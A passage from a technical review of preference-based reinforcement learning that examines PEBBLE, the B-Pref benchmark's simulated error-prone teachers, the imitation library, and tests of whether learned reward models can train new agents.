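| Hopper does a backflip | 50 |
| Quadruped waves a front leg | 200 |
| Walker walks on both legs | 200 |

As in 2017, the evidence for these behaviors is video. Christiano and colleagues used 900 queries for their backflip, 18 times as many as PEBBLE's 50, but nobody scored the two backflips on a common scale, and the 2017 agent had to land upright and repeat the flip consistently. The videos also don't show how many attempts failed. The results with oracle labels make a reduction in queries plausible, but its size is unknown.

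As a simple check that the labels shaped the behavior, the researchers taught the cart to spin its pole clockwise in one run and counterclockwise in another, and the quadruped to wave its left or right front leg. An agent that has just been rewarded for unfamiliar movements might spin a pole or wave a leg regardless of the labels, but it is much less likely to pick the requested direction or leg each time by accident.

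A walker trained on the programmed reward achieved the maximum score using only one leg, because the reward depends on the robot's posture and speed and not on how it moves its legs. With 200 labels, Lee and colleagues trained a walker that used both legs and moved more naturally. They present this as evidence that human feedback can prevent an agent from exploiting its reward. The example supports a somewhat narrower conclusion, because they knew about the one-legged gait and could penalize it whenever it appeared in a clip. Labelers who were unaware of the problem, or who only wanted the robot to move forward quickly, might not have penalized it.

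An oracle would not have penalized the one-legged gait, because it labels by the same programmed reward, which does not favor two legs over one. With enough oracle labels, a perfect preference-learning method would reproduce that gait and receive the full score. The return on the ground-truth reward is therefore the wrong measure for this experiment, and an agent that walks the way the authors wanted could score lower.

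The PEBBLE paper provides less evidence than the 2017 paper about how human labels compare with oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues used the same reward to score agents trained on each kind of label, so they could roughly estimate the gap. Lee and colleagues didn't report scores for both kinds of agent on the same task. Their finding that PEBBLE matches SAC with 1,400 labels applies to labels without mistakes, and they didn't measure how many more it would need from people.

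## B-Pref: a benchmark with simulated human errors

PEBBLE's scores came from oracle labels. Later in 2021, Lee and colleagues published B-Pref, a benchmark that tests PEBBLE and similar methods on labels with deliberate errors. Preference-based reinforcement learning had no common set of tests, which made it hard to compare methods across papers or tell which design decisions mattered. An earlier suite called DERAIL covered preference learning, but only with simple diagnostic tasks. Researchers had also usually simulated labelers that made no mistakes.

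Lee and colleagues considered human labels ideal, but they simulated them for the same two reasons others had used oracles. Simulation was faster, and it let them score results against a known reward.

B-Pref's largest budget is 20,000 queries for one agent, which would take a person 17 to 28 hours to label at the three to five seconds per query that contractors needed in 2017. Testing one algorithm with one kind of labeler, using ten agents on each of the four tasks at the largest budget for each task, would require 440,000 queries, or about 490 hours at four seconds each. *Tell me why* (2024), which adds step-level explanations to PEBBLE, also relied on a synthetic oracle to get enough data for statistical significance, and then used B-Pref's five kinds of error to make the test more realistic.

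### How the simulated teacher answers a query

The simulated teacher is a short program with access to the ground-truth reward. It takes two segments, each $H$ steps long, and adds up their rewards to get the sums $S_1$ and $S_2$. It then goes through four steps:

1. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both below a skip threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the program discards the query. A person might do the same when neither clip shows any of the desired behavior.
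2. Otherwise, if the sums differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the program returns a tie, $(0.5, 0.5)$.
3. Otherwise, the program draws a winner at random, with odds that favor the better segment.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, the program then reverses its choice, like a person who presses the wrong key.

The odds in step 3 come from the Bradley-Terry formula with two added settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

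$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta W_1}}{e^{\beta W_1} + e^{\beta W_2}}, \qquad W_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^i$$

Here $r_t^i$ is the ground-truth reward at step $t$ of segment $i$. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of earlier steps, and at $\gamma = 1$ the weighted sums $W_1$ and $W_2$ equal $S_1$ and $S_2$. Lee and colleagues call $\beta$ the rationality constant. At $\beta = 0$ the program picks each segment with probability 1/2, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the segment with the higher weighted sum more often.

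The benchmark has six teachers. Oracle has unlimited $\beta$, no discount, no reversals and both thresholds at zero, and each of the others changes one setting:

| Teacher | Changed setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | always picks the higher sum |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | often wrong on close pairs, rarely on clear ones |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | reverses 10% of answers |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
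| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | judges mostly by the end of the clip |

Two errors in the paper could mislead someone rebuilding the teachers. The appendix lists $\epsilon = 0$ for Mistake, which would make it identical to Oracle, while the main text gives 0.1. The discussion of the results describes Skip as dropping pairs with similar behavior, but the algorithm drops pairs in which both segments have too little reward, however much they differ.

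### Error rates in numbers

Stoc's chance of picking the worse segment depends only on the gap between the two sums. For a gap of $\Delta$ it is $1/(1 + e^{\Delta})$:

| Gap between the sums | Stoc picks the worse segment |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

These rates depend on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward in a task by ten would leave the best behavior unchanged, but a gap of 0.5 would become 5, and Stoc's error rate on that pair would fall from 38% to 0.7%. The same setting, $\beta = 1$, can therefore produce a careless labeler on one task and a nearly perfect one on another. An algorithm that copes with Stoc on one task but not on another may have faced fewer errors on the first.

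The error rate also changes within a training run. If two 50-step clips from early in training on Walker average rewards of 0.04 and 0.05 per step, their total rewards differ by 0.5, and Stoc gets 38% of such pairs wrong. Later, clips averaging 0.5 and 0.9 per step differ by 20, and Stoc almost never makes a mistake. Its mistakes are therefore concentrated at the start, when the reward model has the fewest labels to correct them.

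On the other hand, Stoc's labels follow the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model uses to predict them. With enough labels, the model could learn how much better one segment is than another from how often Stoc prefers the worse one, which an oracle never does. But estimating these frequencies takes many labels, and a budget of 1,000 or 2,000 may be too small for this advantage to make up for the noise.

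The Mistake teacher reverses 10% of its answers, however obvious the right one is, so it sometimes prefers a robot lying on its back to one that is walking. Because half of all random answers are correct by luck, reversing 10% of the labels is equivalent to answering 20% of the queries at random. That is twice the rate Christiano and colleagues allowed for in 2017, and the PEBBLE and PrefPPO reward models in B-Pref's main experiments do not allow for random answers. If a model could fit each pair separately, it would give the better segment a 0.9 probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a gap of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ between the segments' predicted reward sums. The gap would be the same whether the segments were similar or very different in quality.

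Myopic gives the last step of a segment a weight of 1, the step before it 0.9, and so on back to the first of 50 steps, which gets 0.006. The last 10 steps carry

$$\frac{1 - 0.9^{10}}{1 - 0.9^{50}} \approx 65\%$$

of the total weight, and the first 25 steps together carry about 7%. Suppose that one robot earns 1 per step for 40 steps and then falls and earns nothing, while another lies still for 40 steps and earns 1 per step for the last 10. Oracle prefers the first robot, by 40 to 10. Myopic prefers the second, by 6.5 to 3.4. But if a robot moves about equally well from the beginning of a clip to the end, the two teachers will usually agree, so Myopic probably makes fewer errors on a steady gait than its weights might suggest.

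For Skip and Equal, Lee and colleagues didn't want a fixed threshold, because each task has its own scale of rewards. They made the threshold depend on how well the agent is doing:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

$T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current agent's average return. For example, with 50-step segments, 1,000-step episodes and an average return of 400, an average segment earns $\frac{50}{1000} \times 400 = 20$, and the threshold is 10% of that, or 2. Equal treats sums of 20 and 18.5 as a tie, but still picks a winner between 20 and 17. Skip discards a pair only if both segments earn less than 2. Few segments of a steadily walking robot would earn that little, so Skip should behave almost like Oracle late in training.

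With this formula, multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change Skip's or Equal's answers. Lee and colleagues could have scaled Stoc's $\beta$ similarly but left it at 1 on every task.

### Tasks, runs and scores

The benchmark uses two locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, Walker and Quadruped, and two Meta-world tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into. Agents receive physical readings such as joint angles instead of images, and all four tasks have dense rewards. Lee and colleagues chose these conditions so that difficulty in interpreting images or finding rare rewards would not affect the comparison.

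The largest budgets are 2,000 queries on the locomotion tasks and 20,000 on the robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE collects 100 labels every 5,000 steps on the robot-arm tasks, so labeling with the largest budget continues for a million steps.

Lee and colleagues trained ten agents per setting and reported the interquartile mean with a 95% confidence interval, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend. On the locomotion tasks, the score is the normalized return, which is the agent's return divided by that of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. On the robot-arm tasks, the score is based on the success rate. Their definition of normalized return leaves unclear whether PrefPPO's return should be divided by PPO's or SAC's. This matters for any comparison with PEBBLE because dividing by a lower return gives a higher score.

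Both methods chose queries by ensemble disagreement, and every agent began with unsupervised exploration, including the SAC and PPO agents that learned from the true reward. B-Pref's PrefPPO is therefore stronger than the original 2017 method, which had no exploration phase. Tuning every algorithm for each task made the comparison fairer to the baseline. However, Lee and colleagues probably selected settings by the ground-truth return, which a user can't measure on a task with no programmed reward, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic for such tasks.

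### Results with imperfect labels

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most settings, with large gaps on the two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the simulated teachers Oracle, Skip and Equal, which never prefer the worse segment, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On Quadruped, Equal and Skip were more useful than Oracle.

Lee and colleagues present these results as charts. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, published numerical scores from their own runs with the B-Pref code. They trained ten PEBBLE agents per setting while testing a different reward model:

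| Task and labels | Oracle | Stoc | Mistake | Skip | Equal | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.93 |
| Button Press, 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Sweep Into, 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

These scores come from Metcalf and colleagues, who averaged performance over the whole run, so slow learning lowers a score even if the agent eventually succeeds. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues instead measured performance at the end of training. Metcalf and colleagues also used a different rule for Skip, discarding a random 10% of pairs.

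The Mistake teacher lowered scores most consistently. On Quadruped, 2,000 labels with 10% reversed gave a score of 0.55, about the same as 500 Oracle labels (0.56). The effect was smaller on Walker, where 1,000 Mistake labels gave about the same score as 500 Oracle labels (0.76 and 0.74).

Wrong labels seem to have hurt the PEBBLE agents more than the Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues tested in 2018, when 5% to 10% wrong labels had little effect in most games. But the Atari agents also learned from demonstrations, and their reward model allowed for random answers. Either of these differences, or the tasks themselves, could explain the different results.

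The harm also depends on the error rate, which B-Pref fixes at 10%. At 50%, the labels would contain no information. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) tests rates of 10%, 20% and 40% and reports that its variant of PEBBLE did better with 20% wrong labels than the original did with none.

Stoc's effect varied much more between tasks. It was as harmful as Mistake on Quadruped but didn't change the score on Button Press. The reward scale may explain this, since larger reward gaps on Button Press would mean fewer errors. Lee and colleagues don't report how often Stoc was wrong on each task, so this explanation is hard to check.

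### Why ties might help

The reward model's loss probably explains how Equal could beat Oracle despite giving less precise answers. Suppose two segments earn 20.0 and 20.1. Oracle labels the second one the winner, and training pushes the predicted sums apart, just as it would if the segments earned 5 and 40. Equal calls the pair a tie, which pulls the predicted sums together. This loses the information about which segment is better, but it reflects the size of the difference more accurately.

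In the runs by Metcalf and colleagues, Equal also beat Oracle on Walker at every budget from 50 to 1,000 labels and on Button Press at every budget from 2,500 to 20,000, although some differences were tiny. That consistency suggests the benefit is real and isn't limited to Quadruped.

The case for Skip is weaker. Metcalf and colleagues describe their version as Oracle with a random tenth of the labels missing, which shouldn't be better than Oracle with all of them. Yet it scored 0.05 to 0.09 higher on Quadruped at each of four budgets. Unless the description is wrong, these differences are probably due to chance, and a similar advantage for any other teacher could be too. Equal's lead over Oracle on Quadruped at 2,000 labels was larger, at 0.16, but the standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.15, so this result alone is not conclusive. B-Pref's Skip follows a more sensible rule than random deletion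 and may have helped, though it is hard to see why discarding a correct comparison of two bad clips would help.

If ties do help, oracle labels are not the most useful labels an agent can get. A person who rates two clips as equally good may teach the agent more than a program that always picks one.

Metcalf and colleagues' scores for PrefPPO also show the problem with normalized returns. On Walker with 1,000 oracle labels, PrefPPO scored 1.0 and PEBBLE 0.85, which seems to reverse B-Pref's ranking, yet Metcalf and colleagues describe PrefPPO as learning slowly. Its high score would make sense if they had divided its returns by those of PPO, which may be just as slow, but it is unclear which algorithm they used for normalization.

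### Choosing queries and spacing them out

Lee and colleagues also used the benchmark to study parts of PEBBLE. On Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries, they compared six ways of choosing which pairs to label. The first three chose pairs at random, by ensemble disagreement and by the entropy of the predicted preference, respectively. The fourth, coverage, sought variety by choosing pairs so that no remaining candidate was far from a chosen one. The last two selected uncertain pairs, by disagreement or entropy, and then applied the coverage rule to them.

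Disagreement and entropy worked best. Coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Its poor results may be due to how it measures distance. The program joins the states of a pair's two segments into one long list and compares the lists of different pairs number by number, so two clips of the same gait, recorded half a stride apart, can seem very different. Swapping the two segments of a pair also changes the distance, a flaw that Lee and colleagues acknowledge but consider minor because such swaps would rarely occur. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this version of coverage than against choosing varied pairs in general.

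B-Pref then counted ties with the Equal teacher. Disagreement and entropy sampling led to more ties than the other rules, yet the agents earned higher returns. This partly answers the worry that PEBBLE's entropy rule might waste a person's time on pairs with no clear winner. Close pairs can be useful if the labeler can call them ties, but the finding is less reassuring about people who guess instead, because a guess on a close pair is wrong about half the time.

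Another experiment varied the labeling schedule on all four tasks, using oracle labels and a fixed total number of queries. Compared with a constant number of queries per session, the decreasing schedule doubled the size of the first session and the increasing one halved it. Neither improved performance much on most tasks. Lee and colleagues describe the decreasing schedule as roughly proportional to $T/(t+T)$, where $t$ is the current time step and $T$ is the episode length. If $T$ were 1,000 steps, the rate would halve within a single episode, whereas the 2017 robot schedule took 2 million frames to halve. $T$ probably stands for something longer, such as the whole training run, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code.

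The result is compatible with the 2017 finding that agents can behave bizarrely when all the labels come at the start, because even the decreasing schedule leaves labels for later sessions, and starting with twice as many is a mild change. The best schedule may depend on the labeler. Under Stoc, for instance, early comparisons are the least reliable, so saving more of the budget for later might help, but Lee and colleagues tested the schedules only with Oracle.

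### Softened labels against Mistake

Lee and colleagues tried once to protect PEBBLE against wrong labels, by softening the labels, turning $(1, 0)$ into $(0.95, 0.05)$. They trained five agents on Walker with 500 labels from the Mistake teacher, and the improvement was marginal.

They describe this as following Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues, but the earlier teams made the allowance in the prediction, not the label. Softening applies the same adjustment to correct labels and reversed ones, and the reward model still has to fit both. For a pair that Mistake labels many times, the average target for the better segment drops from 0.9 to

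$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

so the main effect is to shrink the predicted gap from 2.2 to about 1.8. The experiment is evidence that softened labels don't help much on one task at one error rate. It doesn't test the 2017 allowance, which remains a plausible defense against just the kind of error that Mistake makes.

### How much like people are the teachers?

Lee and colleagues chose the values $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the two rates of 10% themselves, without fitting them to data from people. They cite research only for the general claim that human decisions are not perfectly rational. The Mistake teacher's 10% error rate happens to match the upper end of the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues estimated for their contractors. No similar estimate supports the other settings, and different values could easily change which teacher looks most harmful.

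Lee and colleagues also tested each error separately, which makes its effect easier to identify but leaves out combinations. In a single session, a person may judge by the end of a clip, call some pairs a tie and occasionally press the wrong key. Lee and colleagues concede that no single teacher may model human behavior exactly, and they point out that the program can combine errors because its five settings are independent. Their experiments don't show whether the harm from combined errors would equal the sum of the harm from each.

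A more basic limit is that all six teachers judge behavior by the ground-truth reward, however imperfectly. The contractors in 2018 instead rewarded hitting the ball in Pong more than scoring, and no setting in B-Pref produces a labeler like that. Mistake's errors are random, so more labels can average them out. But if labelers consistently reward the wrong event, more labels will only make the learned reward match the wrong goal more closely. Good results with Mistake would therefore be weak evidence that a method can cope with people whose goals differ from the programmed reward.

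The benchmark's dense rewards hide another problem. If an agent has never earned any reward, its average return and Equal's threshold are both zero. The program declares a tie only when the gap is smaller than the threshold, so a gap of zero would not count as a tie, and Equal would pick a winner between two segments that both earned nothing. The 2017 oracle declared a tie in that case. A researcher who moves the benchmark to a task with sparse rewards would need to change this rule first.

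Lee and colleagues list sparse rewards and learning from images as future work. They did not examine in depth whether a learned reward still works when the robot's dynamics or starting position change. They plotted PEBBLE's learned reward against the true one over time and found the two reasonably well aligned on all four tasks. But the plots cover only the behavior of agents trained on the learned reward, so they can't show what the reward model would predict for behavior those agents never tried.

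## Shared libraries and the retraining test

B-Pref's plots compare learned and true reward only on the behavior of agents trained with the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues ran a harder check on Atari in 2018 by training new agents on frozen reward models, and several of these agents failed badly. Studying such failures requires code that other people can modify and rerun, and researchers at Berkeley and their collaborators wrote a set of small test tasks and a maintained library.

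### Tasks small enough to locate a fault

When an agent fails to make a four-legged robot walk, the fault may lie in the reward model, the learning algorithm, exploration or a bug. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced tasks that each test one thing, much as a unit test checks a single function. Freire and colleagues tested several methods that learn from demonstrations, along with an implementation of the 2017 method that Gleave had written for another project. They trained 15 agents per task for 500,000 steps each, with oracle labels and mostly default settings.

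| Task | What it tests | Preference-trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | finding a goal behind ten correct choices | lower returns than methods with demonstrations |
| InitShift | starting somewhere the expert never started | the only method that succeeded |
| Sort | sorting four numbers by swapping them | among the best methods, if the reward model ignores actions |
| NoisyObs | ignoring 20 irrelevant inputs | very different results from seed to seed |

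The average returns were reasonable, but some agents matched an expert while others did little better than random. Small design choices also affected performance. A reward model that took only the state as input did better on Sort than one that also took the action, but the state-only model did poorly on a task where the reward depends on the action.

Branching makes exploration hard. With two options at each of ten steps, an agent acting at random reaches the goal on average once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ episodes, or about 49 times in 50,000 episodes. The reward model learns from a success only if a clip of it appears in a query. It takes several such clips to change the reward much, and by then the agent may have stopped acting at random.

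Freire and colleagues suspect a more general problem. If the agent reaches an excellent state that no label covers, the reward model's output there is arbitrary, so it is probably lower than for a familiar, mediocre state. Training then steers the agent away from the excellent state, and no new clips arrive to correct the mistake.

They tried three remedies. Slowing down the agent's learning helped a little on Branching. A bonus for behavior that was rare in earlier queries helped more, but agents trained with it did poorly on two other tasks, perhaps because they explored too much. The best and simplest remedy was to have the agent take a random action 10% of the time while recording clips for comparison. On every task, this did about as well as the unmodified method or substantially better.

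This fits PEBBLE's finding that early exploration helps, and it takes far fewer resources. But the tasks are tiny, and a 10% chance of a random action may do more harm to a robot that has to keep its balance.

### When the end of an episode gives the task away

In CartPole, a standard beginner's task, the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and outputs 0.3 at every step. An agent that balances the pole for 200 steps collects a total reward of 60, and one that drops it after 20 steps collects 6, so the agent learns to balance well. If the constant were −0.3, the totals would be −60 and −6, and the agent would learn to drop the pole as fast as possible.

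The documentation of *imitation*, the library from Berkeley, says that success in CartPole and MountainCar depends only on the sign of the reward. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. A high score on either task may therefore mean only that the sign was right. The documentation also cites a finding that one demonstration-based method reached a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations, because its learned reward tended to have the right sign.

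Comparisons of equally long clips may not even show whether the reward per step is positive or negative. CartPole's programmed reward is 1 for every step before the pole falls, so any two 25-step clips earn 25 each and the labels contain no information. Freire and colleagues built two tasks with this property, one where each step earns 1 and the agent should keep going, and another where each step earns −1 and it should leave early. Their preference-trained agents ranged from random to expert performance, depending on the arbitrary reward that each model started with, so someone who ran only one seed might report a success that was due to luck.

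The usual fix is to make every episode the same length. If the simulation continues after the pole falls, a constant reward gives both agents the same total, so they learn nothing from it. Christiano and colleagues took this precaution in 2017. The library now enforces it by stopping with an error if it detects episodes of different lengths, unless the user overrides the check. The documentation allows exceptions, such as a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube in an episode that ends if it falls over. Staying upright is such a small part of that task that the ending reveals little about how to do it, though the developers still want researchers to disclose that episode lengths vary.

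### A maintained library without a published score

Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) describe *imitation*, a library of seven methods for learning from demonstrations or preferences, including the 2017 method. Users can combine it with any of seven standard reinforcement learning algorithms without rewriting code built around a single one. They maintain the library partly because a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is, a concern that applies directly to Preference PPO.

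Automated tests cover 98% of the library's code. Such tests catch many bugs, but correcting the code doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn, as Rahtz found with his dropout fix. The developers therefore also benchmarked the library on five simulated robots, with five runs per task. They published scores for four methods that learn from demonstrations, but none for preference comparisons.

In *Add scripts and configs for hyperparameter tuning* (2023), taufeeque9, one of imitation's developers, noted that the preference method still needed tuning on all the tasks. The library's *Benchmark Summary*, as of June 2026, covers the same four methods with ten runs per task and still has no entry for the preference method. The library is a convenient way to run the 2017 method, but its published benchmarks don't show whether its version reproduces the 2017 scores.

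A missing score matters because even the tuned methods' scores changed a lot between the two benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is expert, the tuned method AIRL went from 0.09 to 0.98 on the Ant robot and from 0.99 to 0.63 on HalfCheetah. The tasks also had new versions by then, so the settings may not explain all of the change.

imitation's *Preference Comparisons*, the guide to the method, describes a system that differs from the original in several ways. It chooses queries at random by default and makes the ensemble optional. It also accepts only labels computed from the programmed reward, and mentions human labels as a possible future addition. Anyone who wants to test the method with people has to write that part themselves.

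The best public evidence about this version's reliability comes from its teaching example, in which an agent swings a pendulum upright. The best possible return is close to zero, and anything below −1,000 counts as a failure. Timo Kaufmann co-wrote a change to the example, *Complete PR #771 (Tune preference comparison example hyperparameters) (#782)*, because the old example usually failed. An automated search over 14 settings, followed by manual adjustments, led to a configuration that scored above −200 in 79 of 100 runs and below −800 in two.

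That is far better than Rahtz's one success in three, and with 100 runs the estimate is fairly precise. But the new example also trains for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000, so the old settings may not have been the main problem. The search also relied on the true return, as the tuning for B-Pref probably did. The example in the documentation uses 5 rounds of labeling instead of the 60 in the tested configuration, and different values for two PPO settings, so a reader who copies it shouldn't expect the same success rate.

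imitation's *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, a tutorial on the same task, goes one step further and trains a second agent on the finished reward model. The second agent scores −1,348, but it trains for only 1,000 steps, and a comment in the code recommends 100,000. The tutorial demonstrates how to run a retraining test without providing a meaningful result.

### The retraining test

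McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used the library to study retraining in detail. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train an agent and its reward model together in the usual loop. They call this agent the sampler, because its behavior supplies the clips.
2. Freeze the reward model.
3. Train a new agent, the relearner, on the frozen model, starting from random weights.
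4. Score both agents on the ground-truth reward.

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, whose episodes always have the same length. Both agents learned with soft actor-critic, the algorithm in PEBBLE, and the implementation relabeled stored experience as PEBBLE does but skipped the exploration phase. Each reward model was a single network trained on 2,000 comparisons of randomly chosen 50-step clips. A program that makes mistakes on close pairs, like B-Pref's Stoc teacher, supplied the labels instead of an oracle.

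The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between labeling sessions, but always used 50 sessions of 40 comparisons each. Total training ranged from 1 million steps, or 20,000 per session, to 8 million, or 160,000 per session. For each training length, they trained ten samplers and then five relearners on each of the ten reward models.

With more training, the relearners performed worse even though the samplers improved. Most papers report only the samplers' performance, and a researcher relying on that alone would have picked the 8-million-step setting, which produced the reward models least useful to a new agent.

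McKinney and colleagues present these results as learning curves and don't report a failure rate that could be compared with other work. The 50 relearners per budget also provide less evidence than 50 independent runs would, because five agents trained on the same reward model share its mistakes. Samplers and relearners also had differently normalized rewards, which could affect the gap between them but can't easily explain why relearners did worse as the sampler's budget grew.

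### Why the first agent can succeed where the next one fails

The likely explanation is which clips get labeled. Suppose a cheetah needs 800,000 steps to learn to run well. With a budget of 1 million steps, 40 of the 50 sessions take place before then, so 1,600 of the 2,000 comparisons involve clumsy or partly learned movement. With a budget of 8 million steps, only 5 sessions take place before then, providing 200 comparisons, and the other 1,800 compare one good run with another.

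The datasets fit this pattern. In the examples McKinney and colleagues plot, clips from an 8-million-step run cluster at high rewards, while clips from a 1-million-step run cover the range much more evenly. They suspect that the reward model overfits to good running and learns too little about how to achieve it. One way to test this hypothesis would be to replace some of the late comparisons with comparisons of poor running and see whether the relearners improve.

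The sampler can learn from such a reward model because it never has to start from scratch under it. It learned to move under earlier versions, each trained on clips of roughly how the sampler was moving at the time. If it found a way to exploit one version, the next session could expose the exploit. By the time the labels mostly compare clips of good running, the sampler only needs a reward that ranks good runs. A relearner has to get from flailing to running under the final version alone, and no new label corrects the reward if the relearner finds a loophole.

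In the 2018 Atari study, human contractors labeled new clips far less often than the oracle did. If long gaps in labeling do the same damage on Atari, reward models trained on human labels could be harder to reuse even if every label were correct. Ibarz and colleagues retrained agents only on oracle-labeled reward models, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Long gaps aren't always harmful, though. In a 10×10 grid where the agent has to reach one corner, McKinney and colleagues found that more training between sessions did not noticeably hurt the relearners. The learned reward did drift from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores scale and some other differences that don't affect the best policy. A reward model can apparently get less accurate overall and still lead a new agent to the goal.

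### What an ensemble does for a new agent

The second main experiment used a 20×20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside half. The samplers stayed mostly in that half, so few labels covered the outside half. McKinney and colleagues used 20 seeds to compare single-network reward models with ensembles that averaged the outputs of five networks.

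The ensemble hardly changed the samplers' performance but greatly affected the relearners'. With five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. With only one network, some relearners did much better, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward.

Here the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward directly, instead of training the relearner by trial and error. Any bad behavior was therefore due to the reward and not to a failure to learn.

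A single network can predict a high reward for an unfamiliar cell by accident, and one such cell may be enough to attract the new agent. Suppose the best familiar cell has a predicted reward of 1, and the predictions for 200 unfamiliar cells are random errors around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unfamiliar cell has a higher predicted reward than the familiar one is about 99%. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to $0.5/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.22$ and the chance to less than 0.1%. Real networks make similar errors in neighboring cells and often make the same errors as one another, so averaging helps less than this example suggests, but it still helps.

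This changes how to read the earlier ablations. Rahtz, and separately Ibarz and colleagues, replaced the three reward models of 2017 with one, and their agents still learned. But they judged the change by agents trained alongside the reward model, and an ensemble barely affected such agents in McKinney and colleagues' experiments. Using a single network may have contributed to the failures of Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models, although they didn't test an ensemble on them. McKinney and colleagues didn't report an ensemble on HalfCheetah either, so the evidence that ensembles help new agents comes from a grid world. They caution that the two choices that helped, ensembles and less training between sessions, may not work on larger problems.

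### Does a reward model have to teach anyone else?

One could object that if the first agent does what people wanted, it doesn't matter whether a second agent could learn from the same reward model. McKinney and colleagues partly accept this, since someone who needs only one policy that works passably in its training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward model. But they argue that a method whose reward model can't train a second agent learns a policy from preferences, and that it is misleading to say it has learned a reward function.

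On this view, a failed retraining test doesn't invalidate the 2017 results, because Christiano and colleagues scored the agents that had trained with the reward model. The failure also doesn't matter to someone who only wants one simulated robot to do a backflip.

The reply is much weaker when the reward model will be used to train new agents. A team may want to switch to a better learning algorithm or a larger network without collecting new labels, use the same reward on a slightly different robot, or publish it for others. In each case, a new agent will visit states that the first one avoided, and the first agent's score is little evidence of how the reward model will perform there. The team would have to run the retraining test or keep people available to label the new agent's behavior.

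PEBBLE is somewhere in between, because its agent may continue to train on a frozen reward model after the last label. The agent is already fairly competent by then, so its task is easier than that of a new agent trained from scratch on the same reward model. PEBBLE's scores suggest that this usually works on the benchmark tasks. The longer the agent trains this way, however, the more chances it has to find behavior that no label covers.

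## PEBBLE as a baseline since 2022

PEBBLE soon became the method that other researchers modified and tried to beat. Their papers rerun the unmodified version as a baseline, which gives a check on its scores with new seeds, new tasks and often far fewer labels. Four of the papers describe their reruns in enough detail to compare:

- Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, trained the reward model on cropped copies of the labeled clips and on extra pairs that it labeled itself.
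- Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, paid the agent a bonus, called RUNE, for going where the reward models disagree.
- Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked only about the agent's recent behavior. They call their method QPA.
- Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, filtered out labels that were probably wrong.

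The last two teams also reran Meta-Reward-Net, a 2022 method by Liu and colleagues that adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's critic performs.

All four teams ran the public B-Pref code instead of reimplementing PEBBLE from its description, so any error in that code affects all their results. Kimin Lee and Pieter Abbeel co-wrote PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. The 2023 and 2024 papers share no authors with PEBBLE, so their reruns are more independent checks.

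### Do the scores agree?

The table shows unmodified PEBBLE's scores at the end of training. Each score is an average over five runs of the B-Pref code, followed by its standard deviation. Walker and Quadruped scores are returns out of 1,000, and Meta-world scores are success rates. The table omits Park and colleagues' PEBBLE results because they published only curves.

| Task | Labels | Teacher | PEBBLE's score | Reported by |
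|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | Oracle | 205 ± 103 | Hu and colleagues |
| Walker-walk | 100 | Oracle | 389 ± 163 | Hu and colleagues |
| Walker-walk | 150 | Oracle | 571 ± 168 | Hu and colleagues |
| Walker-walk | 500 | Oracle | 877 ± 44 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Walker-walk | 500 | Mistake, 10% wrong | 749 ± 123 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Walker-walk | 1,000 | Mistake, 30% wrong | 431 ± 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
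| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | Oracle | 491 ± 301 | Hu and colleagues |
| Quadruped-walk | 2,000 | Oracle | 620 ± 194 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Quadruped-walk | 4,000 | Mistake, 30% wrong | 125 ± 38 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Door Open | 2,000 | Oracle | 90% ± 20 | Liang and colleagues |
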